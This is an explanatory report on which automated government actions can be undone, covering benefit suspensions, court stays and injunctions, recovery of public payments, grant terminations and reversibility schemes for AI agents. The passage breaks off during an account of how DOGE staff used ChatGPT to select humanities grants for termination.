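# Which automated government actions can be undone: payments, personnel, data and enforcement

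## Automated government action and how errors in it are corrected

An automated government action is an official act that software wholly or largely selects, decides or carries out, even if a person signs it. Stopping a pension, dismissing an employee, sending a tax file to another department and picking out a person for arrest can all be automated in this sense.

Much of the software used in automated government action only compares one list with another, which does not require artificial intelligence, and governments have used it this way for half a century. In 1977 the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare began Project Match, which compared federal payroll records with the welfare rolls to find government employees who were drawing benefits improperly. *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz 2022) counts the project among the first well-known cases. *Administrative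 Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) cites a federal inventory, updated in April 2026, in which agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI. Of these, 445 were labeled "high-impact", meaning that the system's output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect such things as rights, safety or access to public programs.

No federal statute in the United States defines an automated administrative decision (Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman 2026, *United States*). When officials use ChatGPT to help cancel humanities grants, for example, the people affected must rely on law made for human officials: the constitutional guarantee of due process (notice, a hearing and a neutral decision-maker), the statutes on government records, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies act and how courts review them.

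### Three degrees of automation

In the least automated cases, software makes a recommendation and a person decides. The Social Security Administration, for example, has used a model to identify disability claims that are likely to succeed, so that an examiner can grant them quickly. It used another model to move stronger appeals up the queue. According to Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman, the agency withheld the scores from the people who decided those appeals to avoid influencing them.

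In a more automated process, software produces a list that people sign off in bulk, without examining each name closely. In the most automated, the software itself acts once a condition is met or a date passes, and nobody reviews the case first. For example, British Child Benefit, a state payment to parents, stops automatically if the parent of a 16-year-old does not confirm that the child is staying in education.

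Real programs do not always fit one of these categories. In August 2025 the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), moved from a pilot to a full rollout of a scheme that suspended Child Benefit for parents whose travel records indicated that they had left the country. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports HMRC's position that it used no automated decision-making and that staff made every suspension by hand. No use of AI is documented either. But HMRC used temporary staff instead of the experienced compliance staff it had planned to use, and it dropped an early check of payroll records because the temporary staff lacked the judgment the check required. Since that was the one step that required judgment, the staff's decisions added rather little to the list of parents flagged by travel records.

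### One stopped benefit, in six stages

An invented case shows where errors arise and where someone can still catch them. Carol Dunne, a US citizen with two children, receives a federal family allowance of $600 a month. The agency that pays it runs a *matching program*, a computerized comparison of two sets of records, to find recipients who have moved abroad.

The first stage is selection. On a Monday the program compares two million recipients with airline records and lists 20,000 who seem to have left the country and not returned. Dunne is on the list because she booked a flight to visit her sister and cancelled it the day before, but nothing has happened to her yet. The British travel data had the same weakness, since they recorded passengers' intentions to travel.

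A supervisor makes the decision on Tuesday, approving the whole list after looking at a few dozen entries. The payment system executes it overnight by marking 20,000 accounts as suspended, and the $600 due on Friday does not arrive.

The agency's system then reports the mistaken suspension to the county office that handles Dunne's rent subsidy, which stops the subsidy too because it treats the allowance as proof of eligibility. A debt unit calculates that she has been overpaid since the date of the flight and bills her for $4,200. Dunne pays her rent late, and her landlord charges a fee. She cannot pay the day-care center, which gives her son's place to another child.

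The fifth stage, challenge, begins only when she learns what happened from a letter that arrives after the missed payment. She telephones, sends in school records and files an appeal. Correction comes in the seventh week, when the agency accepts that she never left, restarts the allowance and pays the two missed months together, $1,200. No one has told the county about the correction. The debt is still on file, and the day-care place is gone.

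The agency in this story got a fact wrong and also broke the law. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 requires an agency to verify what a match produces, notify the person and give her an opportunity to contest it before suspending a federal benefit. The Social Security Administration's staff manual (1997) includes the same requirement, but exempts some simple data about benefits already paid from independent verification if a review board has approved the exemption. Ortiz notes that the Act does not cover matches done by hand, and that Congress exempted several kinds of computer matching, including some for law enforcement and tax administration.

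As first enacted in the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 100-503* (1988), the Act also required the agency to wait after giving notice, for a period that depended on the program's own rules and a 30-day standard. Congress later amended the period. A *delay requirement* is a rule that a decided action may not take effect until a set time has passed or a set review is complete. In Dunne's case, the delay would have fallen between Tuesday's approval and the overnight run, and one phone call from her would have ended the matter.

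### Who can correct the error, and with what order

The agency itself has the widest powers to correct an error. It can take a name off the list, reopen a decision, pay arrears, reverse all 20,000 suspensions at once and tell every office that received the data. But it may lack a reason to look for errors. Guidance from the White House budget office directs federal agencies to offer people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where possible. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman add that this guidance binds the agencies but gives citizens no means of enforcing it.

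An appeal body, often a tribunal or an administrative judge, looks at one person's case afresh and can replace the agency's decision with the right one. It would normally restore Dunne's allowance, but it would not normally deal with the other 19,999 people or the county.

A court stands furthest from the event and has the strongest orders. Three of them matter here.

A *stay* suspends an official decision while a court reviews it. In Nken v. Holder, a 2009 deportation case (text on FindLaw), the Supreme Court explained that a stay takes away the source of the authority to act without ordering anyone to do anything. *An Overlooked Footnote in Trump v. CASA* (2026) explains that section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act lets a court stay an agency action by postponing its effective date.

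An *injunction* is a court order that requires or forbids an action, so it can require an agency to resume payments or bar it from interfering with them. Since the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in Trump v. CASA, a federal injunction generally may go no further than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026).

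*Setting aside* a decision means nullifying it because it was unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) describes the traditional view, under which the decision then has no legal effect on anyone and the challenger has to prove only that it was unlawful. The Department of Justice argues that only the parties to the case should benefit, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

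In a case like Dunne's, the dispute over scope affects 19,999 other people. If she wins an injunction, they may each have to sue or join a class action, but if a court sets aside the bulk decision, then on the traditional view all of them are free of it at once.

Final judgments take months or years, so interim orders often matter more. A court deciding whether to grant a stay before judgment considers whether the applicant has made a strong showing that she is likely to win, whether she will suffer irreparable harm without the stay, whether the stay would substantially injure others, and where the public interest lies. The test for a preliminary injunction, as stated in an appeals court ruling on frozen federal funds published on FindLaw, also begins with likely success and irreparable harm. In Nken, the Supreme Court called the first two factors the most critical and held that a mere possibility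 of either is not enough. When the government is the opposing party, harm to others and the public interest merge into one factor.

*Irreparable harm* is harm that a later judgment could not adequately remedy. Even a painful loss does not qualify if a later order can adequately remedy it. A late payment is usually not irreparable harm, because a court or agency can order payment of the amount owed, but losing a home while waiting for the money may be.

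Until 1996, filing a petition for review automatically halted most deportations. Lawyers call this automatic halt *suspensive effect*. Congress repealed the rule and let people continue their cases from abroad. In Nken, the Court then reasoned that deportation is not always irreparable, because people who win their cases can get help to return and recover their former status. It cited the government's own brief for this. That reasoning holds only for people who really are able to return.

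The table sets these corrections against the stages of Dunne's case.

| Stage | What can correct the error there | Who can bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A second check that removes the name | The agency |
| Decision | Verification, notice and a chance to reply; a delay requirement | The agency, under a duty that a statute may impose |
| Execution | A pause, stay or injunction, if it comes before the payment run | The agency or a court |
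| Spread | A separate correction in each office that received the data | The agency and those offices; a court, against offices that are party to the case |
| Challenge | Suspensive effect, or an interim order to resume payment | Congress by statute; a court |
| Correction | A new decision with arrears, or the setting aside of the old one | The agency, an appeal body or a court |

Dunne can't act during the first two stages unless someone tells her they are happening. By the time she can act, the error has spread. An action's *recovery window* is the period afterward in which it can still be undone easily, or at all. Part of Dunne's had passed before she opened the letter.

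### Why automation bears on reversal

Officials stopped benefits wrongly long before they had computers. What automation changes is the number of errors and the time available to catch them.

In Britain, HMRC suspended 3,656 payments in its 2024 pilot, after a payroll check had removed 12% of the matches. In the first full rollout, it skipped that check and suspended 23,794. It later confirmed that 59% of those claims, from about 14,000 families, were eligible. That share may be partly due to an easier test, because HMRC began accepting confirmation by telephone after the problems began. Even so, some families lost income because HMRC had skipped a check it had already tried and knew worked. When staff later ran a simplified version, they restored 5,327 payments without asking the families for anything.

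HMRC scaled up the suspensions in mid-September and noticed a problem around mid-October, when phone calls increased. It had finished with 76% of the eligible claims by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, leaving roughly a thousand eligible families waiting into the new year. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long an average reinstatement took. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, but that is a poor measure of the harm because claimants had to show loss or distress and most payments followed a complaint. A fully automatic system can make all its suspensions within hours, before anyone calls to report a problem.

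Errors are also harder to correct when government records are linked or copied. In New Zealand, a 2025 law required yearly reviews of several benefits, which the government planned to automate in part. Thousands of pensioners and veterans then missed a winter heating payment because a review of one entitlement could stop another, according to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026). This can happen more often as governments link their records more closely. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman describe an American effort, led by the cost-cutting team known as the Department of Government Efficiency, to combine data from 23 systems into one dataset with more than 300 fields. An official who then corrects an error in one of those systems corrects only that copy, not the one in the combined dataset.

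Automation can also make correction faster. A program that stops 20,000 payments overnight can restart them the next night, which clerks could not do by hand. This speed helps with payments, but it is much less useful to someone whose job has gone to another person or whose file has been sent outside the government.

Waiting before suspending payments also costs money. HMRC found 38% of the suspended claims to be fraudulent or incorrect, and estimated its gross savings from the rollout at £60 million. Since March 2026 it has given parents at least a month to reply before suspending payments. At 2026–27 rates, a month of Child Benefit for one child is about £117, so a month's wait across the 9,000 or so bad claims would have cost around £1 million, and somewhat more for larger families. That seems a small loss compared with wrongly cutting off 14,000 families. A month's wait before an arrest,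 or before stopping a very large fraudulent payment, could do far more damage, and would prevent a different kind of harm. Each type of action therefore raises two questions: how much of the harm can a later order undo, and how long should the action therefore be delayed?

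## What it means to undo an action

Carol Dunne, the mother in the invented case, lost several things when the agency stopped her allowance by mistake. The agency corrected the mistake in the seventh week, which affected each loss differently.

Dunne's account went from "suspended" back to "active" and, apart from a line in a log, was the same as an account that no one had touched. This is *exact restoration*, a return to the earlier state with nothing of consequence left over. The two missed payments also arrived, but only after a telephone call, an appeal and weeks of waiting. This is *costly repair*, a return to roughly the earlier state through a process that takes time, money or other people's cooperation. If the agency adds $200 for the distress she went through, that is *compensation*, something of value given for a loss that remains. Her son's day-care place now belongs to another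 child. This is a *permanent loss*, the part of the harm that remains after every available correction.

Official actions that go wrong usually produce all four outcomes, in proportions that vary by case. If the agency had noticed its mistake after a day, exact restoration would have covered nearly all of the harm. After a year, Dunne might have lost her home, and paying the arrears would have repaired much less. Calling benefit suspensions "reversible" therefore means that most of the harm can usually be undone.

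### When exact restoration is possible

Some of the most precise definitions of undoing come from engineers who work on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action as reversible if a second action can return the outside world to the state it was in before the first. Its scheme resembles one that database researchers published in 1987.

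Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, turn this idea into three checkable conditions. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever acted must already be able to restore that state without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. They point out that an audit log can provide the record without meeting the other two conditions.

All three conditions held on the Tuesday evening of Dunne's case. The supervisor had approved the list, but the agency still had every earlier record, could remove any name by itself, and had told no one. A week later the agency still had those records, but it could no longer restore everything by itself because the county had received the news and acted on it.

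Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. They apply the classes to software tools, so the official acts in the right-hand column are only illustrations.

| Class | What recovery takes | An official act that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Looking up a case file |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state, with all three conditions met | Flagging an account, then removing the flag before anyone outside is affected |
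| R2, compensable | A known further step that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Underpaying a benefit by $20 and adding $20 to the next payment |
| R3, hard to recover | A person's intervention, an outside process or open-ended effort; this class includes changes to access | Canceling an employee's building pass and computer account |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery: disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or anything else that no one can recall or compensate | Publishing a witness's home address |

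An action is classified by its worst effect. This makes sense for deciding whether a program may act unsupervised, but it is too coarse for comparing government actions. If an agency repaired a bulk suspension almost completely, but the suspension had revealed one claimant's address to a stranger, it would be in the same class as publishing the whole file. Estimating the shares of the four outcomes shows the difference.

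Engineers also use "compensation" in a different sense. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), another scheme for software agents, it means a later action that offsets an earlier one, such as a message canceling a mistaken notification. The recipient of that message gets nothing of value, so this report would class it as a repair. The engineers' schemes also sometimes differ on which actions are irreversible. *Task-State Governance* includes completed financial settlements and deleted archives. *Revisable by Design* includes only actions for which compensation is impossible or prohibitively expensive, and by that test many mistaken payments are recoverable.

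### How a restored file can erase later work

The algebraic definition assumes that nothing happens between the action and its reversal. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when this assumption fails. In their experiment, an agent edited a text file, and in some runs a second writer then changed it too. The researchers tried three ways of removing the agent's edit, each on four versions of the file.

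Replacing the whole file with a saved copy removed the agent's edit, but in all eight runs where a colleague later changed the file, it also erased that colleague's work. A more cautious method restored the saved copy only if no one had touched the file since, so it kept the colleague's work but also left the agent's edit in place. Merging did best. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two were in separate paragraphs, and it stopped without changing anything when they were on the same line.

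A database test had a similar result. The agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table to undo the agent's action also destroyed that row. The database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against its original state would have passed.

If the colleague's edit is *b*, a good reversal of *a* should leave *b* in the file. It should produce the state that would exist if the error had never happened, which may differ from the state just before the error. Suppose Dunne reported a new address in the third week. If the agency restored its Monday copy of her file in the seventh week, it would erase the new address, and the restored file would contain neither of the payments she was owed by then. "The earlier state" in the definition of exact restoration therefore has to include whatever should have happened since.

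The same action can also be reversible in one system and irreversible in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored the contents of a plain text box, Safari did not, and none of the three restored text from a formatted-text editor. Government records presumably vary in the same way, since an office can restore an overwritten entry only if it keeps old versions. A ranking of actions by how reversible they are can therefore describe only the usual case.

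All of these tests used small files and databases made for the purpose, with one change at a time, and none involved a government system. They show that such failures happen but not how often. The evidence for the class ratings is weaker. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 software tools with AI assistance and describe them as drafts. Sufi alone reviewed a sample of 150, left two undecided, and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the rest. Of the 148 reviewed ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. Waghmare and Sufi do not present this comparison as independent agreement or as a measure of accuracy.

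In the review's sample, the draft had rated 31 tools exactly restorable, but the review gave only two tools that rating. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. The three conditions are clearly worded, but whether they hold is often a matter of judgment, and a cautious reviewer will seldom find that all three do.

### Time, cost, cooperation and reliance

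When an agency cannot restore exactly what existed before an action, it still needs to know how far short its correction will fall. In government cases, that depends largely on four things.

The burden of undoing an action matters, and so does who bears it. Some of the British families whose Child Benefit HMRC restored had to do nothing, while others first had to prove that they were eligible. The two kinds of correction may look alike in the agency's records, but the second took a parent's time on the telephone and perhaps a morning's wages.

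Cooperation from other organizations is often harder to get than money. Dunne's agency can restart her allowance on its own, but it needs the county to restart her rent subsidy and the day-care center to find her son a place. The county may have its own procedure, and the center can refuse.

Other people may also have relied on the change, and some losses are permanent because the only way to reverse them would be unfair to those people. *Metis AI* (Li 2026) describes digital actions whose consequences spread through human systems until no one can undo them, such as a judge publishing a sentence. In Dunne's case, the parents of the child who took the day-care place may have accepted jobs because of it. The center could still expel that child and readmit Dunne's son, but that would harm a family that had done nothing wrong.

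All of this gets worse with time, which is why the recovery window matters so much. A graph of Dunne's case would show the time since Tuesday's approval on the horizontal axis and the share of the harm that a correction at that moment would prevent or reverse on the vertical axis.

The line stays at 100% until Friday, when the payment fails to arrive. It then dips only slightly, because paying her on Monday would still put nearly everything right. After that it falls in steps, as the landlord charges the late fee, the county stops the subsidy and the day-care center gives away the place. Between the steps it declines slowly as she borrows money and worries. It never reaches zero, because the agency can still pay the arrears weeks or years later, and it could rise a little if the center had a new vacancy.

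The timing of the steps matters more than the average speed of correction. An order that came even a day before the center reassigned the place would have saved it, but one that came the day after would have been little better than one a week later. An agency that reports only its average correction time will miss this difference.

Other actions suddenly become harder to undo. A city's decision to demolish a house stays equally easy to reverse until the machines arrive, then almost immediately becomes much harder. Rules can have the same effect. A claimant who misses an appeal deadline may lose the right to arrears, even though the agency could pay them as easily as before. If an office deletes its backups after 30 days, exact restoration may become impossible on day 31.

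### Severity, duration and legal validity

A permanent harm can be trivial. Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is irreversible but no reason for special precautions. A serious harm can also be mostly recoverable, as when an agency freezes a family's savings and releases them before any bills are due. In Sunstein's view, irreversibility amplifies the seriousness of a harm. He compares this to the rule for preliminary injunctions, which requires the harm to be serious as well as irreparable.

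If *H* is the total harm and *r* is the share that corrections recover, the permanent loss is *H* × (1 − *r*). A suspension that does $10,000 of harm, 95% of it recoverable, leaves a permanent loss of $500, the same as a disclosure that does $500 of harm, none of it recoverable. The permanent loss alone doesn't show that an office can undo most of the suspension's harm by correcting the error quickly, but none of the disclosure's.

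Canada's rules for automated decisions group reversibility with severity and duration. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four levels, from little impact, often "reversible and brief", to very high impact, often "irreversible and perpetual". The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) contains a November 2024 revision that joins the three even more tightly, in a single phrase for each level. None of the levels describes a wrongful night in a cell well, because it is severe and irreversible but brief.

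Departments determine their level with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It adds up points from 65 risk questions, so a low score on reversibility can be offset by a high score on something else, and vice versa. A department that does not know the answer to a question is supposed to choose the lowest-scoring option. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat any action their scheme does not recognize as irreversible. Their default seems better here, since an office that does not know how to undo an action will probably have trouble undoing it.

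The European Union's AI Act identifies high-risk uses of AI partly by how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome, a criterion reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 7.2(i)*. The Act stipulates that harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. This rule may make regulators suitably cautious, but it poorly describes a violation that an official notices and ends within the hour, before it has affected anything else.

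Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, distinguish how long a harm lasts from whether it can be reversed. A false debt can sit in a database for ten years and still be deleted in a minute, with little harm done if no one ever consulted the entry. The night in the cell ends by morning but cannot be undone. Khan and Prithula also rank eleven types of harm by reversibility, based on their own judgment rather than measurement, and place financial and occupational harm together as the most reversible. This treats lost money and lost jobs alike, although an agency can pay Dunne from any money it has, while an employer can give a lost job to someone else.

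A court can declare a decision void without reversing its effects. If a court set aside the bulk suspension, Dunne's son would still have no day-care place, and the county would still have to restart her rent subsidy. A government can also reverse an effect while the decision remains valid, as when a city refunds a fine as a goodwill gesture but leaves the finding of a violation on the driver's record.

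### A parking fine, a house and a secret

Suppose a camera misreads a license plate, and a city takes a $60 fine from the wrong driver on Monday and refunds it on Tuesday. The refund does not strictly meet Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, because the driver's bank has seen both transactions. But for most drivers no significant effect remains, so this is exact restoration. If the driver had only $40 in the account, the fine might have caused a $35 overdraft fee and a missed rent payment, and the same refund would have repaired only part of the damage. The difference comes entirely from the driver's circumstances, since the city did the same thing in both cases.

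Suppose a city demolishes the wrong house and the owner's insurance pays its full value. The owner can buy or build another house, which is a costly repair but restores a place to live. The money compensates for the building, while the family letters inside are lost permanently. The owner may be compensated generously even though no one can restore the house, whereas Khan and Prithula write that irreversibility removes the possibility of repair or compensation. Insurance changes who pays for the mistake, not whether the demolition can be reversed. If the owner had already hired a crew to tear the house down, the demolition would still be irreversible, but hardly anything would be lost.

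Disclosing a secret is harder to undo. If a clerk emails a woman's medical diagnosis to the wrong person, deleting the message before anyone opens it restores the earlier state. Once the recipient has read it, deleting the message does not remove the knowledge. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme classes an intended disclosure to outsiders as irreversible even if someone can delete the stored message. The clerk's mistake is also irreversible under the definition of permanent loss, but that definition does not specify how large the loss is. The recipient might be a stranger who soon forgets the woman's name, or might be her employer. A promise to keep quiet could prevent further harm, but she has no good way to check that the recipient is keeping it.

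### The objection that nothing is reversible

Someone could object that even the parking fine was never undone, because the driver still spent a day without the $60. Sunstein makes the general argument that every loss is irreversible because time is linear. A couple who spent July in Greece cannot change where they spent it, and a couple who divorce cannot change the fact that they were married. His later article, *Irreversibility* (2010), extends the point to public health and medicine.

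Sunstein explains that whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it. If the description includes exactly what happened and exactly when, every act is irreversible by definition. But people who worry about irreversible environmental harm mean a lasting change for the worse that is large enough to matter. He also suggests treating reversibility as a continuum, based on how much it would cost to go back.

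The objection seems right, but it applies equally to a refunded fine and a demolished hospital, so it can't help anyone decide which needs more care. People can decide that by comparing how much of each action's effect remains after correction.

The objection is much stronger when the loss itself is time. Being without $60 for a day matters little to most drivers, but the harm to a person wrongly held in a cell is the lost time. *Revisable by Design* treats elapsed time as unrecoverable and leaves it out of its account of what an agent can reverse. That is reasonable for a program editing files, but an account of detention that did the same would omit most of what matters.

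Someone must also judge how much loss remains after an action is reversed, and the agency that made the mistake has a reason to call it small. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, or if what can be done is not enough, and adds that outsiders may never know whether it is enough. In his 2008 essay, he also argues that some losses, such as the loss of a friendship, differ in kind from money and are not equivalent to any sum. Dunne could accept $200 for her seven weeks and still reasonably think that it did not make up for them.

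The recovered share *r* is therefore an estimate, and the person affected may dispute it. An agency's own files are weak evidence for *r* because they record the arrears the agency paid but seldom what the family went without.

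## Public money paid out or held back

Money should be the easiest thing to restore, because any dollar can replace another. When Carol Dunne's $600 failed to arrive, any other $600 would have paid her rent. But a government can make two kinds of payment error. It can pay money it should have kept, and must then recover it from someone who may have spent it, or it can withhold money it owed, and must then pay late. In 2025 a majority of the US Supreme Court treated money already paid as harder to recover than money withheld. Whether that is right depends on how governments collect money and what happens to people who are waiting for it.

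### How a government gets its money back

Suppose a federal agency enters a catering company's $8,000 invoice for payment twice. If a clerk notices before the payment file goes out, she can delete the second entry. After that, the agency has several ways left to correct the error, each slower and more dependent on other people than the one before.

The quickest way to recover the payment is a reversal. Most federal payments go through the automated clearing house, a network in which banks exchange transfers in batches. The network's rules, written by an association called Nacha, allow the agency to send a second entry that takes the $8,000 back out of the company's account. The agency must do this within five banking days after the payment settles, and only to correct a few kinds of mistake, such as a duplicate, a wrong amount or a wrong recipient. It cannot reverse a payment because of a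 change in policy. If the company has already emptied the account, its bank can return the reversal unpaid.

The government can take back large sums quickly. In February 2025 the Federal Emergency Management Agency withdrew about $80 million from a New York City bank account, a week after paying it to the city for sheltering migrants. The city learned of this afterward and sued. Nothing suggests that AI was involved.

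Agencies have much longer to recover benefits paid after someone's death. The agency sends the bank a reclamation notice, normally within 120 days of learning of the death, and can usually reclaim payments made in the previous six years. The bank returns what is left in the account and names the people who withdrew the rest, so that the agency can try to recover the money from them. A bank that did not know about the death can limit its liability.

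If the catering company's bank cannot help, the agency bills the company. If the company has other government business, the agency can deduct the $8,000 from its next invoice, a process called *offset*. The Treasury also offsets debts across agencies by comparing lists of overdue debts with outgoing payments such as tax refunds. The agency must first notify the debtor and give it a chance to dispute the debt, because the agency may be wrong.

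After offset, the government can turn to collection agencies and, finally, a lawsuit, which it generally has six years to bring. The catering company still owes $8,000, but the government becomes less likely to collect it as time passes, and a court judgment may be worth very little if the company is bankrupt.

Instant payment systems remove the first of these methods. A transfer through FedNow, which the Federal Reserve opened in 2023, arrives within seconds and is final. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient can refuse. If the government sends a duplicate payment this way and the recipient won't return it, the government has to go straight to billing. The same speed is useful when the government owes money, because it could put two months of arrears in Dunne's account within a minute of deciding to pay them.

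The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that federal agencies made an estimated $162 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2024. About $135 billion of that was overpayments. The rest included underpayments and payments with too little paperwork to show whether they were correct.

Dividing what agencies recover in a year by this total would not give a recovery rate. Agencies estimate the total by checking a sample of payments and scaling up. For most of the $135 billion, they have not identified the particular payment or who received it, so they can't bill anyone. Money recovered in one year may also have been paid out in an earlier one. A low ratio could mean that recipients can't repay, or only that agencies have not found them.

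### Department of Education v. California

In February 2025 the Department of Education ended 104 of the 109 grants it had awarded under two teacher-training programs. The termination letters were identical apart from names, grant numbers and dates, and listed possible reasons without identifying which one applied. The department processed the terminations in bulk, with no documented use of AI.

Eight states sued. On March 10 a district judge issued a temporary restraining order (a short-term emergency injunction) that blocked the terminations in those states and required the department to keep paying. Grantees still had about $65 million to draw. On April 4, in *Department of Education v. California* (2025), the Supreme Court suspended the order by five votes to four.

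The unsigned majority opinion gave two reasons. One was that the Administrative Procedure Act probably did not let ordinary district courts enforce a contractual duty to pay. The Tucker Act sends contract claims against the government to the Court of Federal Claims instead.

The other reason was what each side could recover. The government had said that it was unlikely to get grant money back once it was paid out, and the majority found that the states had not refuted this. No grantee had promised to return the money if the government eventually won, and the district judge had not required a bond, security that a plaintiff posts in case an early order proves mistaken. The states had said that they could afford to keep the programs running, and if they won, they could sue for the money. If they chose to close the programs instead, the majority said, they would be causing the harm themselves.

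Justice Kagan dissented on both the facts and the law. The states had consistently said that losing the grants would force them to cut back teacher training, and had already forced some cuts. She also thought the majority's main precedent on payment orders did not fit this case because it did not involve the Administrative Procedure Act. The government had not defended the legality of the cancellations in its application to the Court.

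Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, doubted that paying the grants was dangerous. There was no evidence that grantees had rushed to withdraw the $65 million in the 25 days since the order. They generally drew money for expenses they had already incurred, the department could monitor withdrawals, and federal law gave it several ways to recover improper withdrawals. The order was also due to expire in three days.

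This argument depends heavily on how long the order lasts. If grantees had drawn the $65 million evenly over two years, they would have taken roughly $270,000 in three days but $32 million in a year. The majority treated the order as a preliminary injunction, which can last until the end of a case. On that view, more money was at risk than Jackson allowed.

The government could recover the money more easily than the majority suggested. Its debtors were public universities and school systems, which rarely close and usually receive other federal money from which an agency can deduct the debt. Two months earlier, the government had taken back $80 million from New York City in a week. The majority's point is much stronger for a small nonprofit that has spent its grant on wages and cannot repay it. The Court could also have reduced the risk without stopping the payments, for example by asking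 for the promise to repay that it said was missing.

### Programs that close and money that expires

The majority's account of withheld money fits a rich grantee well. A university that pays its trainee teachers from reserves for three years and then wins its case recovers most of its loss. It probably gets no interest, since the United States generally owes none on a claim unless a contract or statute provides for it. At 5% a year, the university would lose nearly $160,000 in interest on each million dollars over the three years.

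Many grantees were not in that position. Jackson's dissent describes Boston's public schools firing several full-time employees, and the College of New Jersey canceling the rest of a program that placed trainee teachers in schools. California State University ended support for 26 students already in its program and withdrew financial help from about 50 who were due to start. If the money arrives in 2028, the university can pay for a new group of students, but the original 26 will have found other ways to qualify or given up by then.

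Calling this harm self-imposed assumes that the grantee had a real choice. A college with reserves has one, and a court can fairly ask it to spend them, but a college without reserves can keep a program open only by taking money from something else. The majority relied on what the states said about their finances. According to Jackson, though, the states had said only that their institutions would have to spend public money or let the public go without teachers.

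The later lawsuit is also uncertain, because judges have disagreed about whether an ordinary grant is a contract. Without a contract, the recipient may have no basis to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. If the claim succeeds, a permanent fund for judgments pays the award, even if the program's budget has expired.

If a grantee wants its grant back rather than damages, the expiry of the funds may prevent it. Congress usually provides money for a fixed period. After that, the agency cannot commit the money to new purposes, but it has five more years to pay commitments it has already made. Then the account closes and the balance is canceled. If an unlawful termination counts as void, the old commitment survives and the agency can still pay it. If the agency has released the money and the period has ended, it may have no power to award the grant again.

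In *City of Houston v. Department of Housing and Urban Development* (1994), the D.C. Circuit appeals court dismissed a city's claim to grant money as moot because the funds for that year were gone. The court said that such a plaintiff must sue before the appropriation lapses and seek a preliminary injunction to keep the agency from spending the money. A grantee who follows the Supreme Court's advice and waits to sue may therefore lose the grant, even if a claim for damages survives.

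A court can avoid some of this by ordering an agency to hold the money until the case ends. The government then has no payments to recover if it wins, and the grant is still available if the grantee does. But the grantee has to survive without the money in the meantime.

### Courts that block a freeze but do not order payment

Since 2025, some courts have cancelled the government's decision but left payment to the agency, whereas the district judge's order in the teacher-training case covered both. On August 7, 2026, a federal appeals court blocked the freeze of thousands of grants under two Biden-era laws, the Inflation Reduction Act and the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. But it held that it could not force agencies to pay out the grants, as Guillén reported in *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (2026). The freeze was another bulk decision with no documented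 use of AI.

A ruling like this removes one obstacle to payment, but the agency may still review each grant, question invoices or look for a lawful reason to end the grant. In the terms used for Dunne's case, the account is "active" again, but nobody has ordered a payment.

A court order blocking a funding pause may not last. The White House budget office paused a wide range of grants and loans in a memorandum that it later withdrew. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*, the D.C. Circuit then vacated a judge's order protecting recipients from the pause, because the withdrawal had made the lawsuit moot.

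Another climate case in the D.C. Circuit arose from a $20 billion Environmental Protection Agency program that awarded grants to eight nonprofit organizations to finance clean-energy projects. The money was in accounts at Citibank, which stopped releasing it in early 2025 after requests from the government. The agency then terminated the grants. Reports put the sum in dispute at either $16 billion or $20 billion. The larger figure covers the whole program, but only five of the eight organizations sued, and their original awards came to a little under $17 billion, so the smaller figure is closer to the amount at issue in the case.

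The Citibank accounts show that preserving money may not preserve what it was meant to fund. Freezing an account keeps all the money in it, and lifting the freeze restores access at once, but an organization that could not pay its staff during the freeze may have closed by then.

### How ChatGPT helped to end humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for historical research, archives, museums and similar work. In April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon's 143-page ruling in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the government chose them.

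Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) first rated grants made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for their connection to diversity programs and other subjects that the president opposed in new orders. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had experience with grants or the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and sorted the results under headings including "Craziest Grants".

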